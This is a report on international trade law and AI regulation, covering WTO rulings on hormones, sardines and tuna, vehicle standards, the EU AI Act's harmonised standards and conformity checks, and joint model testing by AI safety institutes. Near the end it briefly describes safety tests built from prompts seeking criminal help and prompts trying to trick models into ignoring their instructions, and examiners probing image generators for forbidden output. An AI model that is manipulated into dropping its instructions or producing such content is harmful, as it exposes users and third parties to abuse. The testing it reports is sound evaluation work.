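In the 1980s the EU banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. Their challenge covered six hormones, and Codex had narrowly voted to adopt standards for five of them. In 1997 a panel ruled against the EU, partly because the ban set a higher level of protection than the Codex standards. The panel reasoned that a rule "based on" a standard must provide the same level of protection.

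The WTO Appellate Body rejected that reasoning in January 1998. It held that a rule can be based on a standard and adopt only some of its elements. The SPS Agreement uses "based on" in some paragraphs and "conform to" in others, and the Appellate Body assumed that the negotiators had chosen the words deliberately. The panel's reading would also have turned Codex standards, which are recommendations, into binding law. The Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation without much clearer wording.

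It also held that choosing a higher level of protection is a right in itself and not an exception to a general duty. A complaining state must therefore make a case that the stricter rule breaks the treaty before the other state has to defend it.

The stricter rule still needs a risk assessment under Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body interpreted this requirement generously. A government can rely on an assessment by another state or an international organisation, and it may follow a minority of qualified scientists. The assessment doesn't have to show that the risk exceeds a minimum size. It can also cover risks outside the laboratory, in "the real world where people live and work and die", including the risk that farmers misuse a drug. But the assessment must reasonably support the rule.

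The EU lost because its evidence did not meet that test. Several of the scientific reports it cited, including JECFA's, had concluded that the hormones were safe for this use if farmers followed good practice. Other studies showed a general cancer risk from hormones, but did not examine the tiny residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert had told the panel of a possible risk of up to one in a million, but had not studied those residues either. The EU was entitled to consider misuse by farmers, but had not assessed that risk.

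The panel had almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, MGA. The United States and Canada knew of assessments but declined to submit them because the material was confidential, and the EU still lost. Governments that want to restrict an AI system could face the same difficulty, since its developer holds much of the evidence about its risks.

The ruling suggests that the EU could defend its ractopamine ban better than its hormone ban. EFSA examined ractopamine specifically and found the evidence for a safe dose too weak, though it did not find the residues harmful. A panel might conclude that gaps in the evidence justify only a provisional ban under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which requires a government to seek better evidence and review its rule within a reasonable time.

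The EU could not rely on the suffering of pigs on American farms under the SPS Agreement, which covers risks to people and animals within the importing state's own territory. It would have to raise that concern under other trade rules. In a 2014 case over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body accepted that public moral concern about cruel hunting can justify a trade restriction, though it faulted the way the EU applied the ban.

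### What the hormone ban cost

The EU did not lift the ban. In July 1999 WTO arbitrators estimated that it was costing the United States $116.8 million a year in lost exports and Canada 11.3 million Canadian dollars. They allowed the two countries to block European imports worth up to those amounts. The American sum was less than 0.1 per cent of the value of EU exports to the United States that year. The United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on selected European goods, including Roquefort cheese, whose French makers had nothing to do with beef.

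In 2003, after commissioning new studies, the EU made the ban on one hormone permanent and the bans on the other five provisional. It said that it now complied, but the United States and Canada kept their duties. The WTO Appellate Body reviewed the continued duties in *United States* (2008). It did not decide whether the new ban was lawful, and the duties could stay. Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute* quotes the US Trade Representative, Susan Schwab, as saying that a state under such duties has to do more than claim compliance.

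The Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated the EU unfairly by consulting two experts who had worked on JECFA's evaluations of the same hormones. The scientists who know most about a standard are often those who helped write it, so a panel may struggle to find advisers who are both expert and impartial. Finding them could be harder for AI, because fewer people outside the companies that make the most capable systems have experience of testing those systems.

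The two sides settled in 2009. The EU kept its ban and opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, initially 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000, while the United States reduced its duties and then dropped them. Canada made a similar deal in 2011. Other countries could use the quota too, and beef from Australia, Uruguay and Argentina took up a growing share of it. In 2019 the EU therefore agreed to reserve part of the quota for American beef, with the reserved amount rising to 35,000 tonnes over seven years.

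### Sardines: a standard counts without consensus

A 1989 EU regulation let companies sell canned fish as sardines only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, a species from European waters. Peru catches a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard reserves the plain name "sardines" for the European species but lists 20 others that sellers may call sardines with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained that the EU had ignored this standard. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, describes the issue as whether a state can challenge another's trade restriction using a standard that the WTO did not write.

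The EU argued that a standard counts only if the body adopted it by consensus. In its 2002 report on the case, the WTO Appellate Body disagreed. The TBT Agreement takes many of its definitions from a guide by ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. The guide's definition of a standard requires consensus. The treaty's definition omits that requirement, and a note extends the treaty to documents not adopted by consensus. The Appellate Body concluded that the negotiators had dropped the requirement on purpose. It added that standards bodies could still require consensus in their own procedures.

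Nobody had shown that Codex lacked consensus on sardines, and the report of the meeting that adopted the standard mentions no vote. The Appellate Body could therefore have ruled for Peru without deciding whether a standard requires consensus. Its interpretation that consensus is not required still matters, because it means that a standard adopted by a narrow vote, such as the one on ractopamine, can have legal weight. The panel in the hormones case had taken the same view of standards under the SPS Agreement.

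The EU also argued that it had used the Codex standard, because its regulation followed the part about the European species. The Appellate Body replied that a state must consider every relevant part of a standard. It compared the EU's argument to saying that a law setting the minimum driving age at 16 does not concern people under 16. A standard can't be the basis for a rule that contradicts it, and the EU banned a name that Codex allowed.

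Finally, the EU argued that the standard would confuse European shoppers, who took "sardines" to mean only the European species. The evidence did not show this for most member states, and a label with the country's name would tell shoppers which fish they were buying. The Appellate Body ruled that Peru had to prove the standard would work, rather than the EU having to prove it would not, and that Peru had supplied enough evidence. In 2003 the EU changed its regulation to let companies sell other species as sardines if the label adds the scientific name.

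The regulation was older than the TBT Agreement, but the Appellate Body held that the duty to use standards applies to existing rules as well as new ones. Governments that legislate on AI now may therefore have to reconsider their laws if an international body later adopts a standard on the same subject.

The ruling also shows how little room the TBT Agreement leaves for stricter rules. Suppose an international standard required companion chatbots to remind users every three hours, and the treaty covered such software, which is uncertain. China's two-hour rule would ban a chatbot that only met the standard, much as the EU banned Peru's labels. A complaining state would have to show that a reminder every three hours was enough for China's aims, which would be difficult because researchers do not know how well either interval protects users.

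### Tuna: who can make an international standard

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and Mexican boats catch the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. The United States does not allow tuna caught this way to carry a "dolphin-safe" label. The definition under a regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, allows the label if the catch killed or seriously injured no dolphins, even if the boat surrounded them. Mexico argued that this definition was an international standard and that the United States should have based its rule on it.

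In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that the definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna that Mexico relied on against the United States was not an international standard. Under the TBT Agreement, a body is international only if it is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The Appellate Body interpreted "open" using a decision that all members had adopted in 2000 in the TBT Committee, where they discuss product rules. That decision requires membership to be open without discrimination and members to be able to take part at every stage of writing a standard. The Appellate Body looked for discrimination both in the rules on joining and in practice.

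Countries could join the dolphin agreement only if its existing parties decided by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body said the invitation would be a formality only if it was issued automatically when a country asked to join, and Mexico had not shown that it was.

The committee's decision contains six principles for writing standards. Locks (2023), in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*, a presentation by a lawyer at the WTO Secretariat, explains what they involve:

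| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish proposals and give enough time for comments |
| Openness | Let every member take part at all levels |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no country, region or supplier, and use procedures that seek consensus |
| Relevance and effectiveness | Respond to regulatory and market needs, and to scientific progress |
| Coherence | Avoid overlap with other international standards bodies |
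| Development | Help developing countries to take part |

A small or new organisation can qualify as an international standardising body. The Appellate Body accepted that a body that had written only one standard could qualify if WTO members recognised its work. Recognition is easier to show when many countries take part and the body follows the six principles. *Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, describes this as combining a broad definition with closer scrutiny of a standard's quality.

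The ruling is not easy to reconcile with the Sardines decision, under which a standard need not be adopted by consensus, because the third principle calls for procedures that seek consensus. Codex probably satisfies both, since it votes only after members have tried to agree. It is less certain that a body that went straight to a vote would.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a few willing states could start writing international standards for AI. Those states could apply the standards among themselves, but under the ruling, the TBT Agreement would not oblige others to use them unless every WTO member could take part in the drafting. The same would be true of tests that a few governments or companies designed in private.

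The United States still lost the tuna case on another ground. Its label rules were strict about surrounding dolphins with nets but much laxer about boats that harmed dolphins by other methods elsewhere, which put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage. The United States changed the rules twice. In 2017 arbitrators allowed Mexico to impose $163 million a year in trade retaliation, but in 2018 the Appellate Body accepted the latest version of the rules. A state that is free to ignore a standard must still treat imports fairly.

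### Do the vehicle rules count?

No WTO panel has decided whether WP.29 makes international standards. If it does, even WTO members that have never joined a vehicle agreement must use its rules as a basis for their own.

The 1998 Agreement is easier to join than the dolphin agreement was. Governments concluded it under UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe. UNECE members may become parties, as may other UN members that take part in certain UNECE activities. UNECE must invite any UN member to take part in discussions that particularly concern that member. This invitation seems to be automatic, and the Appellate Body would treat an automatic invitation as a formality. The 1958 Agreement has similar conditions, and states that have joined neither agreement can attend WP.29's meetings.

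Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the UN and cannot join either agreement, so on a literal reading WP.29 is not open to all WTO members. But Taiwan cannot join Codex either, and the EU accepted in the sardines case that Codex was a recognised standards body. A panel would probably hesitate to adopt a reading that disqualified both bodies. Lin's *Legal Analysis* (2020), a master's thesis from Taiwan, examines the question for the 1998 Agreement's rule on electric vehicle safety.

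A stronger objection is that, under the 1958 Agreement, the EU could often pass a UN Regulation alone until 2017 and still can when few other parties attend. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of impartiality. The United States could also argue that it is excluded in practice, because it relies on self-certification.

Global technical regulations avoid both problems, since any party that votes can block one and a state can apply them without issuing approvals. The negotiators also seem to have had trade law in mind, because the parties state in the preamble that they intend to use global technical regulations "as a basis for their technical regulations", the wording of Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement. This is evidence that these governments regard the regulations as the kind of standard that the TBT Agreement covers, though it does not bind a panel.

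The EU takes a similar view of WP.29 as a whole. Its free trade agreement with South Korea, applied since 2011, recognises WP.29 as the relevant international standard-setting body for vehicles. The EU and the United States each defend the system their own carmakers know best, and American trade officials have complained when countries accept only vehicles that meet UN Regulations and shut out those built to American rules.

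Because there are two texts on driverless vehicles, the United States could base its rule on the global technical regulation and the EU on the UN Regulation, and both would be using an international standard. A European carmaker could not use Article 2.4 to make the United States accept Dutch approvals, because the global technical regulation contains the same safety requirements but no duty to accept other countries' approvals. Where an older UN Regulation and global technical regulation differ in substance, a state could choose the one that suited it and still claim to follow an international standard.

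Opting out of a UN Regulation would not release a state from the TBT Agreement. Viet Nam accepted no UN Regulations when it joined the 1958 Agreement, so it need not admit products approved under them. But Viet Nam is also a WTO member, so if UN Regulations are international standards, it must still use them as a basis for its own vehicle rules, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims. The right to opt out may help WP.29's regulations qualify as standards, because the TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory.

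The new rules for driverless vehicles would be difficult to enforce in this way even if they qualify, because vague wording leaves a state more freedom to depart from a standard. A panel could see at once that the EU's sardine regulation contradicted Codex. It would have much more difficulty establishing that a national rule contradicts the requirement to drive as safely as a competent and careful human. China plans to add more detailed provisions to the common text, and it could present them as an explanation of what careful driving means on Chinese roads.

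### Recognition for a few and equal treatment for all

Trade law rests on the principle that a state should not favour one member's products over another's. The TBT Agreement applies this principle to product rules in Article 2.1 and to testing in Article 5.1. A mutual recognition agreement seems to do the opposite, since it gives its signatories' products or laboratories easier access than those of other countries.

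In the earlier invented example, a chatbot developer spends €80,000 on preparation and €120,000 on adjustment and testing in each market. If the EU and Japan recognised each other's laboratories, a European developer could enter both markets for €80,000 + 2 × €120,000 = €320,000. If the agreement covered only European and Japanese products, a Kenyan developer would pay 2 × €200,000 = €400,000. If it covered any product tested by a European or Japanese laboratory, the Kenyan developer could hire one of those laboratories and pay the same €320,000, plus the cost of working with a laboratory abroad. The broader agreement treats developers far more equally, although Kenya's own laboratories would still lose business.

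The 1958 vehicle agreement resembles the second version, because a carmaker from a country outside it can also apply for an approval.

The TBT Agreement allows mutual recognition between a few countries, and Article 6.3 encourages it. Its ban on discrimination in testing also applies only to suppliers in a "comparable situation". The EU could argue that a product tested in a laboratory it has assessed is not comparable to one tested in a laboratory it knows nothing about. This distinction is reasonable as long as other countries have a genuine chance to show that their laboratories are equally good. Otherwise the recognition agreement favours its members for reasons unrelated to the quality of their laboratories.

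In practice that chance can be hard to get. The FDA needed years to assess the EU's medicine inspectorates, and a regulator with limited staff will naturally start with its largest trading partners. Article 6.3 encourages members to be willing to negotiate with others but does not require them to reach an agreement. Smaller countries benefit more from recognition that depends on published criteria, such as accreditation against an international standard, because a laboratory can meet the criteria without waiting for its government to negotiate.

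Recognition of different rules is harder to defend if it depends on where a product comes from. If the EU carried out its 2025 statement by accepting cars built to American standards only when they came from the United States, South Korea could complain that the EU rejected identical cars from Korean factories, even though the safety argument was the same for both. The EU could avoid the complaint by accepting such cars from anywhere, but it would then open its market to countries that had offered nothing in return.

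### Enforcement without the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Panels still hear cases, but if the losing state appeals, the case stops. The WTO does not adopt the panel's report, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after losing a case the EU had brought against its ban on nickel ore exports.

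Under an arrangement that began in 2020, the EU, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and some other WTO members instead send appeals between themselves to arbitrators, whose decision is binding. The United States and India have not joined. If the treaty covers chatbots, China could therefore get a final ruling against an EU rule on them even if the EU appealed, but the United States could not. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without the WTO's permission against a state that blocks a case by appealing.

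Most disagreements never reach a panel. Governments raise them in the TBT Committee, often while the rule is still a draft. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* counts 3,337 notifications of product rules in 2019, including some on drones and autonomous vehicles, up from 3,000 the year before. By 2023, according to Locks, members had notified around 80 measures on cybersecurity, 65 per cent of them since 2020. A preliminary WTO estimate put the imports affected by each complaint about such measures at $159 billion on average. That figure measures trade in the products concerned, not trade lost, so it probably reflects the size of the electronics market more than the harm the rules do.

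*From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) argues that the committee has become a unique place for governments to review one another's AI rules before a conflict grows. It does not depend on the Appellate Body, and regulators can fix an unclear definition more easily in a draft than in a law. But the committee cannot order a government to change anything, so a government determined to depart from a standard can listen to the objections and do so anyway. Azevedo also wants further reforms to keep the treaty useful for digital technology.

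Large economies can put pressure on each other directly. The EU and the United States made their 2025 statement on car standards as part of a deal about American tariffs, without a WTO ruling. Peru won its case against the EU over canned fish because both sides accepted the judges' decision, and would have had much less bargaining power on its own.

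## The EU AI Act: whose standards and whose tests count

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies, although WTO members have promised to base their product rules on international standards. The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device, but it states those duties in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a number. Harmonised standards are meant to give companies more precise requirements to check their products against.

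### How a standard can stand in for the law

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

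If the maker of a hiring tool keeps the logs that a standard describes, an authority that finds them inadequate has to show why. The standards are voluntary, so the maker may use its own method instead, but then it has to convince the authority that the method satisfies the Act. Trade law gives a similar presumption to states that adopt an international standard.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before it publishes a reference to it.

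The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. British experts can therefore help write the standards for the AI Act, on which Britain had no vote. The national bodies of Kenya and the United States are not members, but large American companies can usually take part through European subsidiaries, which a Kenyan start-up is unlikely to have.

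### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission made the request in May 2023 and wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

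In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. If national bodies respond well to a draft during the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without the usual final vote, and the committee deals with the national bodies' comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Skipping the vote saves time, but companies may have to work with a standard that contains a fault somebody pointed out before publication.

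The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. That was almost three and a half years after the Commission requested standards. Drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 documents in development by the CEN and CENELEC joint committee and 18 published, including one on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. By October, only EN 18286 gave companies a presumption of compliance with the Act, and that presumption covered quality management but not, for example, the accuracy of their systems.

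The EU postponed the duties because the standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also attributes the delay to governments that were slow to set up their national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
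| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay spares companies the expense of building their own methods and then rebuilding them to fit the standards. But a job applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 will not have the Act's protection. The delay's effects may also last beyond the new dates, because the maker of a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only after making a significant change to its design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years.

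If the standards bodies fall further behind, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. The Commission would then control the text more directly, and outsiders might find it harder to influence. The existing process has drawn criticism too. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

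### Why the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has existed since December 2023 and covers much of the same ground as EN 18286. Companies around the world use it to show that they manage AI responsibly. CEN can adopt an international standard in full as a European one, and the Commission says that European standards should preferably build on international ones. However, the Commission asked for a separate standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

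ISO/IEC 42001 differs in letting each company decide what is good enough. The company sets its own objectives for AI, assesses its risks and chooses controls from a list, explaining why it leaves any out. It must consider the effects on people, but it decides how much risk to accept. Two companies can therefore both hold a certificate while tolerating very different error rates in their hiring tools.

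The Act limits that freedom because the duties come from the law. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the page for EN 18286, reproduces part of an October 2025 draft. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, the companies that supply AI systems. The contents list includes a strategy for complying with the law, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

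The two standards still have much in common. The draft takes definitions such as "audit" and "competence" from the common text that ISO and IEC use for all their management standards, and another annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company can extend one management system to satisfy both. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone gives no presumption of compliance with the Act.

Another WTO member could object that the EU has passed over an international standard. ISO and IEC are open to national bodies worldwide, whereas CEN and CENELEC are not, so under the reasoning in the tuna case ISO/IEC 42001 looks more like an international standard than EN 18286. The EU would have a better defence than it had in the sardines case, where it banned a label that Codex allowed, because a company can follow both AI standards at once. The EU could also argue that a standard that lets companies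 choose their own acceptable risk is inappropriate for a law meant to protect other people. It could also point out that EN 18286 is voluntary, but that argument is weaker because companies that ignore the European standards can lose the right to check certain systems themselves.

### What the standards say about behaviour

EN 18286 requires the maker of an AI system to have procedures for testing, correcting faults and keeping records. A company could meet all of these requirements with a product that works poorly, as long as it reported the results honestly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's contribution as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life.

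The standards on accuracy and robustness should come closer to behaviour standards, but the Act largely lets the maker set the pass mark. The maker must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A standard can therefore specify how to measure errors without fixing how many are acceptable.

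In a hypothetical example, two makers sell face-recognition systems that compare 50,000 football fans with a list of people banned from the stadium. One sets a threshold at which its system flags one innocent visitor in 1,000, and the other accepts one in 100,000. The first system would stop about 50 innocent people per match, and the second about one every two matches. The second would probably also miss more banned fans, so neither maker is obviously wrong. Both could follow a standard that prescribed only how to measure errors. Buyers could compare the figures, but fans would have no say in the choice.

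The Act itself sets rules for what an AI system may do. It bans certain uses, including some forms of manipulation and social scoring, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless that is obvious. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material.

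A system built for that purpose is clearly illegal. A general image generator is illegal if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome and its maker lacks adequate safeguards. These can include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and dealing with reports of abuse. They are adequate if they reflect the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material. The rule excludes cartoons and allows edits to an existing intimate photo that do not expose more of the person or alter the sexual activity shown.

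The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply. Suppose an examiner makes 1,000 determined attempts and gets one forbidden image. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts by users in a month would produce about 100 such images. One authority might call that a reproducible failure, while another might consider the safeguards adequate. No harmonised standard is being prepared to settle the question, because none of the ten areas in the Commission's request for standards concerns the bans.

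The EU has reduced the number of authorities that have to judge the same AI system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems whose maker also makes the underlying general-purpose model, which is a model that can do many kinds of task. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its models, so the AI Office judges ChatGPT for all 27 EU countries. A Spanish company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model normally answers to the Spanish authorities. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will and, if not, why.

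### Who checks a high-risk system

For most of the listed high-risk uses, makers will check their own systems. They draw up the technical file, confirm that the system meets the requirements and sign a declaration, much as American carmakers do. Notified bodies, which are outside organisations approved by a national authority, have a smaller role.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
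| Hiring, credit, schooling, policing and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety parts of products such as medical devices and lifts | The maker or a notified body, depending on the law for that product |
| Systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside check | The Commission |

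Missing standards affect who does the testing. For some products, the maker may avoid an outside check only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements. Until such standards exist, a maker of face-recognition software needs a check by a notified body.

For cars and aircraft, the Act instead calls for the EU to build the Act's AI requirements into existing vehicle and aviation laws. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. So even if the Act's high-risk rules had already applied, the dispute over Tesla's driving software would still have gone to the committee on vehicle approvals.

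Self-checking makes it easier for foreign companies to sell in the EU. An American maker of a hiring tool needs a representative in the EU but no test by a European laboratory, and it can sign the same declaration as a German competitor. But no independent body has tested the tool before employers start using it. The authorities have to find faults after sale, and bias in a hiring tool is harder to spot than a faulty brake because rejected applicants seldom learn how the software scored the others.

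### Testing bodies outside the EU

For systems that need an outside check, a laboratory's location matters. Under Article 39, a body established outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with its country. If Japan has no such agreement, a Japanese laboratory cannot qualify, however competent it is. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

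*Recital 127*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, connects this rule with the EU's WTO commitments. Under the recital, the EU should make it easier to recognise competent bodies wherever they are. The European Commission should explore international instruments for this and pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

The EU's recognition agreements cover only the sectors that the two sides have listed, and the 1998 agreement with the United States does not list AI. American laboratories would need a new annex for the EU to recognise their AI tests. The annex on medical devices, where AI is already common, was one of those that failed.

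Switzerland lost such access for its medical devices in May 2021, when new EU rules on these devices began to apply and the EU did not update its agreement with Switzerland to match. Talks on the wider relationship between the two had just collapsed. Swiss makers had to appoint representatives in the EU, although their factories and products had not changed. A country that negotiates an agreement on AI tests would face a similar risk each time the EU revised the Act, as it did about two years after adopting it.

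A European notified body may still subcontract specific tasks to foreign laboratories if the maker agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result. It therefore has a reason to check the subcontractor closely, and it keeps the client and part of the fee.

The Act has no procedure for recognising another country's AI rules as equivalent. Within the EU, the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to identify by August 2027 where product laws, such as those on medical devices, already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. The Commission can then limit the Act's overlapping duties for those products. The EU could in principle make the same comparison with Canadian or Japanese law, but it would have to trust foreign authorities to enforce that law.

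### Goods, services or both

The TBT Agreement's duties on international standards and recognition apply to products. It expressly excludes services, which fall under another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Many AI systems could come under either treaty. Driving software installed in a car is part of a product. A chatbot that a Portuguese user reaches through a website run from California looks like a cross-border service. The status of a model that customers download is less clear, and WTO members have disagreed about how to classify electronic deliveries since they began a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998.

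The EU's position is awkward because its Act treats AI systems as products, while in the WTO's debates on electronic commerce it has long maintained that electronic deliveries are services. An example in the draft of EN 18286 counts an AI system as placed on the market when a company offers it for sale on a website. The EU also notified its proposal for the Act to the TBT Committee in 2021.

The two treaties can apply to the same law. In a 1997 case about the EU's import rules for bananas, the Appellate Body held that one measure can affect both trade in goods and the services of the companies that distribute them. The AI Act applies to physical medical devices and online hiring tools, so a complaining state might well argue under both treaties.

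| Question | If the AI system is a product (TBT) | If it is a service (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a state use international standards? | Yes, as a basis, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate | No general duty; a panel takes into account standards that the state itself applies |
| May two states recognise each other's approvals? | Yes, and the treaty encourages it | Yes |
| What must they offer other states? | The treaty encourages them to be willing to negotiate | An adequate opportunity to negotiate or to show that they deserve the same recognition |

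Classifying chatbots as services would therefore give the EU more freedom to ignore ISO/IEC 42001, but also a firmer duty towards countries outside its recognition agreements.

### Recognition under Article VII

Article VII of the GATS lets a state recognise education, experience, licences or certificates from a particular country when it decides who may supply a service. The state can do this through an agreement or on its own initiative, and need not extend recognition to every country at once. It must not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

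If the EU recognised Japan's approvals by agreement, it would have to give Kenya an adequate opportunity to negotiate its way in or to obtain a comparable agreement. If the EU recognised them on its own initiative, it would have to let Kenya show that its own approvals deserved the same treatment. Kenya would have no right to succeed in either case. States must also promptly tell the WTO's services council when they open talks on a recognition agreement, so that others can ask to join before the talks reach a substantive phase. Where appropriate, they should base recognition on criteria agreed between many countries.

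The negotiators wrote GATS Article VII with suppliers such as doctors, accountants and banks in mind. It is uncertain whether the article covers the approval of a chatbot, since the regulator is judging how the service behaves and not who supplies it. The article fits testing laboratories better, because they sell a service and the EU accepts a foreign laboratory's qualifications when it authorises it. On that reading, Kenya could invoke Article VII after an EU agreement with Japan on AI tests, even if the systems tested were products.

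### Objections to the EU's AI rules

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the Act's list of banned systems could conflict with both treaties. A case under the GATS might follow the Appellate Body's 2005 ruling on American restrictions on online gambling. The United States had promised access to its market for gambling services, and the judges treated a ban on supplying them over the internet as a quota of zero. The EU has made broad promises on computer services. A foreign company with a banned AI system could persuade its government to argue that the ban breaks those promises, though the EU might reply that social scoring or hiring software is not a computer service.

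The EU would then rely on the treaty's exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect public morals, health and privacy. The United States persuaded the judges that its gambling laws served public morals, but it could not show that they treated foreign and domestic suppliers of remote betting on horse races alike. The EU is in a better position because its bans apply to European and foreign makers on the same terms. Its case looks strongest on the new ban on intimate images, which came after Soprana's article, because few governments would want to attack that ban in public. A dispute is more likely over the paperwork for ordinary high-risk systems, because far more companies have to produce it.

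Soprana also argues that trade law can guide AI regulation as it develops. In practice, much of that would have to happen in the TBT Committee, where governments question one another's rules. But Lachmann (2025) analysed a database of trade concerns about digital products and finds that they increasingly don't fit the idea that raising concerns defuses tension through dialogue. China, the EU and the United States are prominent in these concerns, and AI and cybersecurity are among the contentious subjects.

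Some disagreements still leave room for a technical compromise. If other governments object that Europe does not recognise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the EU could accept a certificate as evidence for the clauses that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with the European standard and require extra proof only for the rest. Compromise is harder on the ban on social scoring, because the EU considers the practice itself unacceptable, as it does the use of growth drugs in cattle.

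## General-purpose AI models: shared tests, partial acceptance and open disagreement

Most governments do not approve chatbots before release, so other governments have no approvals to recognise. Some governments have started to test models together, and two American states will accept equivalent federal rules on one narrow subject. The other arrangements are mostly voluntary promises. On many questions of behaviour, the maker's own rules are the only ones that cover a chatbot in nearly every country.

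### Three joint tests

Public institutes that test advanced AI have worked together in a network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Members have run three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test rather than to judge the models.

For the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on the same public questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores each institute obtained. The maths score is the percentage of correct answers. The reading score, also out of 100, combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gave.

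| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score was 89.9. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the gap between their scores to limits on answer length and to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text. After they fixed these problems, the scores almost matched.

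The reading scores differed because the American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the others gave the model basic ones. No institute had made a mistake, but if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

The second test, in early 2025, looked at what models refuse to do. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Many prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model graded the answers, and then people from the participating institutes graded them again.

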